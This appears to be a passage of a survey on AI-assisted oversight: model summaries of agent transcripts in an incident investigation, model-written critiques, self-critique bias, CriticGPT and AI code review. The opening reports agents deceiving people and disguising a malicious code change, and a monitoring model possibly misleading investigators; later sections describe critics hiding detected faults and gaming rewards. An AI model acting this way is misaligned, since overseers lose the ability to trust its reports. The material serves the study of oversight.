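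OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts that it found with a simple search for the message board's location, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and believed that agents in their set had written another six. With one message in 100 unaccounted for, the upper limit on the missing share is about 4.7%, which fits their estimate that they had the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. The check worked because the messages came from a different source than the transcripts, whereas reading more of the original 285 transcripts would not have revealed what was missing from the set.

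The investigators couldn't read 1,300 such transcripts, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol go through all of them twelve times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The model listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. AI agents based on the same model then read the highest-rated passages, along with some random ones, and wrote reports. The investigators themselves read many of the messages and parts of many transcripts, mostly parts the AI agents had picked out. They estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of computing.

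Wijk and colleagues describe how unreliable this was. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed a whole category of behaviour that was found only in follow-up analysis. For one behaviour, the estimated share of agents involved ranged from about 20% to about 50%, depending on how strictly the model interpreted the definition. The AI agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings, and the investigators had no time to read much of the analysis from several of the searches.

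GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries were also often written from the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private code repository under a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another agent running the same model review the episode, it suggested that the summary might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, when the summary had actually understated it.

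About 5% of the agents in the incident were themselves running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators say they can't rule out that the model misled them on purpose. They didn't notice it lying, but they aren't confident they would have. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors, but that investigating by hand in the time they had would have been completely infeasible.

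## What model-written critiques reveal and what they leave out

A model's summary of a long transcript can leave out the one step that matters. A critique is more specific because it describes a fault and often its location. This can save an overseer a lot of work, since checking a reported fault is often much easier than finding it.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made up of clauses that each contain three conditions joined by "or". The solver has to set every variable to true or false so that at least one condition holds in every clause. In the paper's example, a proposed answer makes *g* true and *a* and *f* false. The critique is that this breaks the clause "*g* is false, or *f* is true, or *a* is true", which anyone can confirm by looking up three values. Without the critique, an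 overseer might have to check every clause to find the broken one. Solving the puzzle could mean trying many of the 512 ways to set its nine variables.

One valid critique proves the answer wrong, but if the clause it names is satisfied, the overseer still has to check all the others before accepting the answer. Some critiques are also no easier to judge than the answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, where a critique may raise economic questions that are just as hard.

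*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports a large difference between how well models answer questions and how well they critique answers. With GPT-5.4 as the reference judge, the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, but 95.3% of its critiques reached the right verdict on other answers. The 95.3% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a critic would be right if it always gave the more common verdict.

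### The first test with people

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested critiques on topic-based summaries, which cover what a text says about one topic. They trained a language model to write the summaries and critiques, using human examples that included about 15,000 critiques of such summaries. In one example, the summary says a story is set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

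In the experiment, raters read a summary and listed as many faults as they could, with no time limit. They could consult the source text, which was 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long. Some summaries came from the model, some from people trying to write a good summary, and some from people who deliberately included a subtle fault. For each kind of summary, some raters saw critiques from the model and others did not.

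The model wrote eight critiques of each summary, with a different amount of randomness each time. The researchers removed duplicates, sorted the rest by the model's own estimate of how helpful they were, and showed that estimate beside each one. Raters could click a button to copy a critique into their list and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

Raters who saw the model's critiques listed about 50% more faults in about the same time, and most of the faults they listed came from the model. They found at least one fault in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54% without critiques, and the average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional faults were minor, but raters also found more serious ones. In an earlier version, raters found 0.74 faults per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight.

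To check whether assisted raters' lists were longer only because they had copied bad critiques, the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries, and so knew what was wrong with them, to judge the critiques. Assisted raters had found the intended fault 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted raters. The writers judged 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted raters'. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance. At those validity rates, the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

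This is good evidence that critiques help people find faults, but the evidence that they improve overall verdicts is weaker. Saunders and colleagues had first used critiques to help people compare answers, measuring accuracy against the judgments of groups of five unassisted raters. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, but the improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. Even in the main experiment, assisted raters missed 55% of the planted faults. The task was also fairly easy. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary.

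### Scoring the answer and the critique

The critic in this study wrote a critique whenever the researchers asked for one, even if the answer was perfect. They therefore trained the same model to answer two yes-or-no questions, whether an answer has a flaw and whether a given critique is valid and helpful. Each score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two replies:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

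A developer can use the flaw score to decide whether to ask for a critique, and the helpfulness score to decide whether to show it. The developer can also generate several critiques and pick the one with the highest helpfulness score (best-of-n).

One summary in the study described property rights and religious freedom as "foremost principals". A critique that changed the word to "principles" scored 0.73 for helpfulness, while one that proposed adding an "l" scored 0.13. These scores matched the human raters' judgment that only the first was helpful. But all five critiques in this sample were about the same spelling mistake, so even the best was trivial. A developer who needs to find serious faults would have to score severity as well. Developers also have to balance missing real faults against reporting spurious ones, as OpenAI later did with CriticGPT.

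Saunders and colleagues also had the model revise its summaries. Revising with a critique seemed to work better than revising directly only when the model first chose the best of several critiques. The results were noisy, and choosing the best of several direct revisions may have worked at least as well.

### Faults that a model detects but does not name

Since the same model wrote answers, scored them for flaws and wrote critiques, Saunders and colleagues could compare the three abilities. They measured each one by the quality of the answers it leads to:

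1. Generating (*G*): the model writes one answer, and *G* is its average quality.
2. Discriminating (*D*): the model writes two answers, and the one with the lower flaw score wins. *D* is the average quality of the winners.
3. Critiquing (*C*): the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person checks whether the critiques are valid and how severe the faults are, and the answer with the less severe fault wins. *C* is the average quality of the winners.

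The gaps between the abilities are then

generator–discriminator gap = *D* − *G*

generator–critique gap = *C* − *G*

critique–discriminator gap = *D* − *C*

To see how the last gap can arise, suppose one summary gives the wrong year for a battle and another is nearly perfect. The model gives them flaw scores of 0.8 and 0.3, so it picks the better one when discriminating. But when it writes critiques, it says only that the first summary's wording could be clearer, and it correctly notes a small omission in the second. A person who relies on the critiques picks the summary with the wrong year.

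For summaries, people judged answer quality. Discriminating and critiquing both led to better answers than generating alone, but discriminating did better than critiquing, and the gap was about the same for larger models. Showing people eight critiques of each answer instead of one helped, but still seemed to fall short of the flaw score. The researchers concluded that the models probably had relevant knowledge that their critiques left out.

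On the puzzles, a program checked the answers and critiques. Discriminating also did better on 3-SAT, but critiquing did better on addition and on a reading-comprehension test. This is probably because the program threw out invalid critiques, a check the flaw score lacked, so the model could guess at faults without penalty.

The gap on summaries doesn't prove that the model detected a specific fault. Saunders and colleagues note that the model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor, in which case there would be no particular fault to name.

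An overseer who sees no critique can't conclude that the answer is sound. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are faulty and the critic produces a valid critique for 24 of them. Of the other 76 answers, 16 are still faulty, which is 21%, down from 40% of the full set. A developer could use the flaw score to send some of those 76 for closer review, particularly those with a high score and no convincing critique. Reviewers would know that these answers may be faulty, but they would have to find any flaws themselves.

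Training could make this worse. If developers reward answers in which nobody confirms a fault, they will favour answers whose faults the critic can't explain.

Newer reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so readers can see a similar gap directly. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a maths problem that contradicts itself about how much yarn someone used. DeepSeek-R1 identified the contradiction in its reasoning but didn't point it out in its answer. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven reasoning models on requests for recommendations that contained a false premise. The models detected the problem in their reasoning in about 24,600 responses, but in 26.9% of those they didn't identify it in the final answer. These faults were in the user's request, but someone who reads only the final answer misses the warning in the same way.

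### Rewarding a critic for the right reasons

The critics in the 2022 study learned by imitating people. Many newer ones learn by reinforcement, so their developers need a way to score critiques. Scoring only the verdict leaves a loophole, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain. They trained a model to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and based its reward on how close the grade was to an expert's:

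reward = 1 − |critic's grade − expert's grade|

Under the original reward scheme, a critic that correctly gave a proof a 0 got the full reward even if it had invented the fault it cited. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of critiques. It checks whether the claimed faults exist and whether they justify the grade. The researchers multiply the critic's original reward by the meta-verifier's quality score, so a correct grade with a worthless justification gets no reward.

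The critiques' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss in grading accuracy. But the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the critic may partly have learned to write what the meta-verifier tends to accept.

Another approach is to reward a critique for its effect. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) has a model write several revisions based on the critique, and the reward is the share of them preferred to the original. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that 96.2% of a sample of 600 critiques gave the right verdict, but the sample contained only critiques that had helped turn a wrong answer into a right one. Nearly all of those would have the right verdict, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the critic misses faults.

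A fairer test compares a critic's claims with faults that people have already found. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides annotated errors for this purpose, and *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) checks critiques of proofs against experts' annotations. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares critiques with a checklist drawn from human feedback:

F1 = 2 × matches / (claims in the critique + items on the checklist)

If a critic makes six claims and three of them match items on a four-item checklist, its F1 is 0.6. The score falls when the critic misses items or adds claims that people didn't make. A critic can also lose points for reporting a real fault that people overlooked. In *EnGRICH*, GPT-5.5 rather than a person writes the checklist and scores the critiques.

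These tests of critiques don't measure whether reading them helps people judge better. Evidence from actual use is also indirect. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive, but these reactions don't show how many faults the reviewer misses.

### Critiques of critiques

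People who can't judge an answer may not be able to judge a critique of it either, so one proposal is to have a model criticise the critique. Saunders and colleagues motivate this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they take. People who only demonstrate answers can teach a model to solve only what they can solve themselves, but by judging answers they can also teach it to solve problems whose solutions they can check. With a critic, they need only recognise a valid critique, which extends the range of problems further, and each added layer of critique extends it again. The analogy holds only if models find the decisive objection whenever one exists and people recognise it.

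Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 college graduates and five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions. (This is not the Wen who led the RLHF study.) At the first level, a participant read two people's answers and reasoning, then gave a verdict on the question. At the second, another participant also read two such critiques before giving a verdict. On high-school maths, accuracy rose from 66.3% for people answering directly to 82.5% at the first level and 90.6% at the second.

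But a second-level verdict uses the work of five people. A majority vote of five direct answers was right 81.8% of the time, and a vote among first-level critiques, with similar total effort, was right 86.6% of the time. Across the five tests, the second level beat the better of these two votes by zero to four percentage points, or fewer than three questions out of 64. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling several people's work. The second-level participants also contributed something of their own, scoring three to nine points higher than a majority vote of the answers and critiques they had read.

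The researchers then used harder questions, on which models did better than the participants. Two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model wrote the answers and critiques, and people gave the final verdict.

| Test and model | People alone | With two model answers | With critiques added | With critiques of critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, small model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Maths, large model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
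| English, small model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, large model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Seeing the model's answers produced the largest improvement. Adding critiques helped in three of the four cases, and adding critiques of critiques hurt in three of them. If these tests also had 64 questions, as the percentages suggest, each of these later changes is a difference of one to five questions. The results are weak evidence for adding one layer of critiques and almost no evidence for adding more.

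Models did worse as judges of critiques. In a test by Wen, Lou and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model mostly followed what it read. It gave the right answer 98.4% of the time when given two correct answers, but only 1.1% of the time when given two wrong ones.

Shao and colleagues nevertheless rely on critiques of critiques to label proofs automatically. Their system writes many critiques of each proof and checks the claimed faults several times. If no claim survives, it labels the proof correct. In the last two rounds of training, this replaced human labelling entirely, and they report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every critique misses a proof's faults, the proof is wrongly labelled correct in the next round's training data.

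People find checking a model's assessments harder than the 3-SAT example might suggest. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI judge was wrong and 17% where it was right.

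Giving several people the same critique may also make their verdicts less independent. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using one AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper can't establish a pattern, but if the critique did pull the ratings together, a vote among these people would be less informative than it appears.

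### When a model criticises its own work

Using the same model as author and critic is often most convenient. Saunders and colleagues did this, and human raters found larger models' self-critiques more helpful, even though it was harder to find fault with those models' summaries. OpenAI also uses the same model to write and review code. Whether such a critic is strict enough depends partly on where its own work appears in the conversation.

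Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate outputs such as code changes, and ran tests to find out which code changes were correct. When a change appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message, a correct one had a 0.99 chance of being rated higher than a faulty one. This fell to 0.92 when the model had written the change in its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the change in a single response. Most of the difference came from higher ratings for faulty code. Stating who had written the code had little effect on its own.

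This leniency is easy to miss in testing. When the critic rated another model's code, the chance stayed at 0.99 under every arrangement. A developer who tests a critic on a fixed set of other models' outputs could therefore overestimate how well the critic will review its own outputs.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar effect by inserting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply:

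blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 models not specially trained to reason was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't start doing so unprompted. A model scored the results against known answers, and Tsui checked a sample by hand.

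Inserted errors make the problem look easier to fix than it is. When Tsui put models' naturally occurring mistakes in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models could recover from inserted errors but gave a correct final answer at most 1.9% of the time when their own reasoning was wrong. However, Khullar and colleagues' critics did much better on their own code when it appeared in a new conversation, so starting a new conversation can help on some tasks.

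Shao and colleagues had a related problem with proofs. When their model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then rewarded the model for honest self-assessment as well as proof quality, with self-assessment making up 24% of the reward.

Using a different model as the critic avoids a model's leniency towards its own work, but the two models may still share errors, as Goel and colleagues' work on similar models suggests. A model is also not always worst at judging itself. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests critics on reasoning about audio, two models judged their own reasoning better than that of other models. A developer has to test the critic on the outputs it will review, in the same conversational arrangement, and with errors that arose naturally.

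## Choosing which critiques to show

A critic can almost always find one more thing to object to. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives the example of a Python function that ChatGPT wrote to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether a file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in "/safedir2". CriticGPT, the critic the researchers trained at OpenAI, reported this security hole. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading and that printing error messages could reveal internal details. The researchers acknowledge that it overstated how serious these other issues were.

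A longer list of comments is more likely to include the fault that matters, but it also contains more spurious claims. Each of those takes time to check, and an overseer who believes one may reject a sound answer. Trębacz, whose account of OpenAI's automatic code reviewer came out in December 2025, gives a rule for deciding whether a comment is worth showing:

expected value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

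Suppose a correct comment about a serious bug saves two hours, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is then worth showing if its chance of being correct is above (5 + 10)/(120 + 10), or about 12%. If a correct comment would save only ten minutes, the chance has to be above (5 + 10)/(10 + 10), or 75%. Only bugs that the overseer would otherwise have missed should count toward the time saved.

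The rule applies to the next comment, which may be less accurate than the list's average. Suppose 60% of a critic's first four comments are correct, but only 45% of its first eight. The last four then contain 1.2 correct comments on average, or 30%. For faults that take up half an hour, the threshold is 15/40, or 37.5%, so the developer should stop at four, even though the average for all eight is above the threshold.

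### Training a critic on planted bugs

CriticGPT learned by reinforcement from human ratings, unlike the earlier critics of Saunders and colleagues, which imitated human examples. It started from a GPT-4 model, and its training data came from real programming requests to ChatGPT. Most of the data went through these steps:

1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
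2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code to confirm that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
3. The contractor compares four critiques of the code, three from models and one made from their own description. They rate each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it names the planted bug, whether it misses any clear and severe problem (its comprehensiveness), and whether it contains a nitpick or a fake problem. They also rate its overall quality relative to the others.
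4. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score well on it.

The planted bug gives the rater something specific to look for. Without one, a rater has to check obscure claims and notice faults that every critique missed, and can easily end up ranking critiques by style. Many unaltered answers also have no serious fault, so the critic learns little from critiques of them. Raters agreed less when they had no known bug to refer to, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that this produced a worse reward model. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, although the researchers used GPT-4 rather than people for that comparison.

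Training on planted bugs also taught the critic to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. After reinforcement learning, it could be less comprehensive on natural errors than ordinary ChatGPT prompted for a critique, though the critic's claims were more often right.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues developed Force Sampling Beam Search to get longer critiques without retraining the critic. It uses the format of CriticGPT's critiques, in which each comment follows a highlight, which is a passage quoted from the answer.

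1. The program adds the marks that open a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage and comment on it.
2. It samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest.
3. It removes the ending of each, forces another quotation, samples four continuations of each, and again keeps the best two.
4. It stops after four rounds, when it has 28 candidates: four from the first round and eight from each of the other three.
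5. It picks the candidate with the highest final score:

final score = reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

Here is how the choice changes with the modifier for three hypothetical candidates:

| Candidate | Reward-model score | Final score at 0.1 | at 0.3 | at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 highlights | 2.0 | **2.2** | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 highlights | 1.6 | 2.0 | **2.8** | 4.0 |
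| 6 highlights | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 | **4.3** |

Going from two highlights to four lowers the reward-model score by 0.4, or 0.2 per highlight, so the procedure selects the longer critique at any modifier above 0.2. Going from four to six lowers the score by 0.45 per highlight, so selecting the six-highlight critique requires a modifier above 0.45. The modifier is therefore the largest drop in score that the developer will accept for one more highlight. It counts a nitpick and a security hole equally, so any difference in how the procedure scores them has to come from the reward model.

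The researchers tried four modifiers, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five highlights. Settings with more highlights made critiques more comprehensive but added spurious claims. The researchers used the four-highlight setting for their standard version. The same search also made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but it couldn't reduce their spurious claims to a low rate.

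### CriticGPT against human reviewers

The human critiques came from contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs, and raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know the relevant programming libraries, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

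On natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. This test used only errors that an earlier rater had noticed, so it provides little evidence about the natural errors that people usually miss, which are the ones they most need a critic to catch.

The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and much more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT's but more than people's. CriticGPT alone did not match this combination at any setting of the length modifier. Raters preferred the edited critiques to purely human ones only 60% of the time, so editing did not make them more popular than CriticGPT's own.

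CriticGPT also found problems outside programming. The researchers ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When it identified a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of them.

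These percentages cover different sets of answers, because the 24% is a share of only those in which the critic found a problem. If the critic found a problem in a quarter of the answers, the downgrades would amount to 6% of all answers, no more than a second reading produced without the critic. There was also no answer key, so some downgrades may have come from convincing but mistaken critiques.

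### Which answers to review first

Developers can also use the reward model's critique scores to choose which answers people review. They generate and score a critique of every answer, then have people start with the answers whose critiques score highest. McAleese and colleagues found that this raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of hallucinated problems.

Suppose 600 of 10,000 approved answers deserve a lower rating and reviewers have time to check 500. A random 500 would include about 30 of these bad answers. If 24% of the 500 answers at the top of the list are bad, reviewers who start there would see 120. But 480 bad answers would remain among the other 9,500, which is 5.1% compared with 6% at the start. Ordering the list helps reviewers see more bad answers in the same time, but it barely lowers the share of bad answers among those nobody reviews. A developer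 still needs a random sample of the unreviewed answers to estimate how many are bad.

A simpler alternative is to order the answers by a flaw score like the one Saunders and colleagues used. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to give such scores for planted bugs. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. So a developer who ordered answers only by the classifier's score would rank some faulty answers near the bottom, even though a critic could have explained their faults.

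### Whether better critiques lead to better verdicts

McAleese and colleagues assume that raters who catch more faults will provide better training labels. They tested something close to this on difficult programming competition problems, where a test suite shows which solutions are correct. Contractors saw one solution that passed and one that failed, each with a critique, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy.

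The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power for these problems. ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure. Another difficulty is that the critic may list serious faults in both the correct and the incorrect solution. Any serious fault it names in the correct one must be spurious, and the contractor has to work out which list is real. A critic can therefore be good at naming known bugs and still be of little use for telling which solution is correct.

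It is also unclear how many spurious claims to accept when the labels will train a model. To find the best balance, a developer would have to repeat all of training at each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. They also warn that a critic may introduce its own consistent biases. If it always objects to a harmless coding habit and raters believe it, the next model will learn to avoid that habit.

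A critic rewarded for human preference may also learn to persuade, as other models do when developers select outputs that people approve of. The planted bug partly protects against this, because the rater knows whether the critique names it. Raters have no such reference for the critic's other claims, and they agreed less about nitpicks and comprehensiveness than about the planted bug. In one published example, CriticGPT gave two firm security warnings about an encryption program, and the researchers say at least one was hallucinated. A direct test would measure how often people believe spurious claims before and after the critic's training, much as Wen and colleagues did for answers.

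The programs CriticGPT reviewed were also short. The answers in its training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens, and none of the tests involved multiple files. Trębacz, who devised CriticGPT's search procedure, later wrote that this work had shaped OpenAI's methods but was not suitable for practical deployment.

### Code review in practice

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared project as a pull request, which others review before anyone merges it. OpenAI's newer reviewer can search the whole project and run code, whereas most earlier systems received only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding text. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-5, this access helped the reviewer catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. As of October 2025, it handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

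OpenAI chose to accept lower recall (the share of real faults that the reviewer reports) in exchange for higher precision (the share of its comments that are correct). Trębacz argues that safeguards often fail because people find them too impractical to use, and that developers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer. Under the rule above, a false alarm then counts for more than the time it wastes, because it also makes people less likely to read the next comment.

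Public projects offer at best suggestive evidence that noisy reviews do harm. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that developers merged 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by AI, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. In 60% of the abandoned requests that only AI had reviewed, fewer than a third of the comments contained keywords associated with important problems. But they didn't measure this in the merged requests, which may have had equally noisy reviews. Projects may also leave the changes they care least about to AI, which could help explain the lower merge rate.

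For training, Trębacz recommends nearly the opposite balance. Over-sensitive automatic checks are acceptable when they supply the reward for a model that writes code, because no one has to read the false alarms. These checks can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer in everyday use often has to guess what the programmer intended. OpenAI therefore treats the training checks and the everyday reviewer as separate systems. This doesn't settle the right balance for people who label outputs with a critic's help, because they do have to read the false alarms.

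### How often developers act on comments

When OpenAI's reviewer leaves a comment, the author changes the code 52.7% of the time. Studies of public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, report very different rates. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) checked whether code that an AI reviewer proposed ended up in the project. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analysed developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a popular review tool. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted the comments that someone had marked as resolved.

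| Study | Comments included | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | AI suggestions that propose code | The project adopts the code | 16.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit comments with a reply | The developer accepts the comment | 36.4% |
| Trębacz | Comments by OpenAI's reviewer | The author changes the code | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Comments by OpenAI's Codex | Someone marks the comment as resolved | 54.8% |
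| Cynthia and colleagues | Comments by GitHub's Copilot | Someone marks the comment as resolved | 72.9% |

Much of the variation probably comes from what each study counts, and none of these rates is a good estimate of how often the reviewer is right. Developers can fix a problem without using the proposed code, which lowers the adoption rate, and can mark a comment as resolved without fixing anything, which raises the resolution rate. Only about 9% of the CodeRabbit comments in Lin and colleagues' projects received a reply, and people may be more likely to reply when they disagree.

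Zhong and colleagues also found that projects adopted 56.5% of the code proposed by human reviewers, more than three times the rate for AI reviewers. Human reviewers know the project better, but they can often hold up a change until the author responds. In Chowdhury and colleagues' data, AI reviewers only left comments and never formally requested changes.

Developers' reasons for rejecting comments are more informative. In Lin and colleagues' study, common reasons were that the comment was wrong, redundant, outside the scope of the change, or inconsistent with the project's coding practices. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 112, the developer had written the code that way on purpose, and in 67 the suggestion was incorrect. In another 114, the developer had accepted the comment but nobody had marked it as resolved.

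A more direct check is to have experts judge the comments without seeing how the developer responded. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) did this for 150 comments, and the experts considered 60.7% of them real issues. The more often developers acted on a tool's comments, the more favorably the experts tended to judge them (a correlation of 0.69 across 11 review tools). Developers' actions are therefore a reasonable guide for comparing the precision of tools, though two of the researchers work for companies whose tools were included.

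### Faults that the reviewer leaves out

A reviewer that comments only when it is certain can have a high acceptance rate and still miss almost every defect. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 known defects in open-source Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them, then had AI systems review those requests. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1% of the defects, though 78.0% of its comments were useful. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third.

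Other AI models decided which comments counted as useful or as hits. The measure of usefulness includes valid suggestions about style, so a reviewer can score well while missing the defect. The defects are also harder than average for people to catch, because whoever merged the original request missed them or let them through. Finding a third of them would therefore be a real addition to human review, but it is far too few for a report of no defects to mean that the code is sound. Trębacz warns that teams could start to treat such a report as a guarantee.

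Zhang and colleagues show how much the ranking of tools depends on the relative importance of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*). They combine the two in a standard score:

F = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* / (β² × *P* + *R*)

Values of β below 1 give more weight to precision, and values above 1 give more weight to recall. The tool Cubic has a precision of 75.5% and a recall of 46.6%. CodeRabbit has the highest recall, 49.9%, and its precision, calculated from its published scores, is about 55%. At β = 0.5, Cubic scores 67% and CodeRabbit about 54%. At β = 2, CodeRabbit is slightly ahead, with 50.8% to Cubic's 50.5%. Ten of the 15 ranked tools are in the top five under at least one of the weightings that Zhang and colleagues list.

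To calculate recall, that study took the issues developers fixed after the review and measured what share of them the tool had reported. This leaves out faults that both the developer and the tool missed, so true recall is probably lower. Lists of faults compiled by experts also have gaps. Across 50 pull requests with such a list, three or more tools independently raised the same concern in 41 cases where the list had no matching entry.

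Critics miss a larger share of the problems in larger code changes. Zhang and colleagues' combined score, which weights precision and recall equally, was nearly 28 percentage points lower on pull requests of 1,000 lines or more than on those of up to 50 lines. Almost all of the decline was in recall. This supports the objection to CriticGPT's short samples, since a critic that is comprehensive on one function may report only a small share of the problems in a large change.

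### Improving precision and recall together

Changing the length of the list reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better critic can reduce both. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.1-Codex with access to the project had higher precision and recall than GPT-5. But *SWE-PRBench* (2026) reports that adding unstructured file contents made models worse at finding faults that depend on context, apparently because the extra text diluted their attention. OpenAI's reviewer could search for relevant information, which may explain why access to the project helped it.

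The critic can also revise its list before anyone sees it. Pereira and colleagues compared reviews written in a single attempt with reviews that the model had repeatedly criticised and revised. Revision improved both detection of known defects and the usefulness of comments for all four models. *CR-Bench* (2026), the first version of the benchmark, had found that revision caught more defects but produced much more noise, especially with smaller models. Both versions show the gain in detection, so it is better established than the gain in usefulness.

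Using more computing power for each review also helps, up to a point. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three of Anthropic's Claude models 90 code changes written by AI agents. All 90 had passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter criteria. The largest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. For the smallest, Haiku 5.5, the figure fell from 78% to 51%. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected only about 9% of the correct changes, so their errors were mostly failures to flag wrong ones.

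That result depends on what counts as wrong. For 32 of the 55 changes, the original bug report may not have required what the stricter tests checked. Without those cases, the advantage of high effort over low was no longer statistically supported for any model. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes an AI code review tool.

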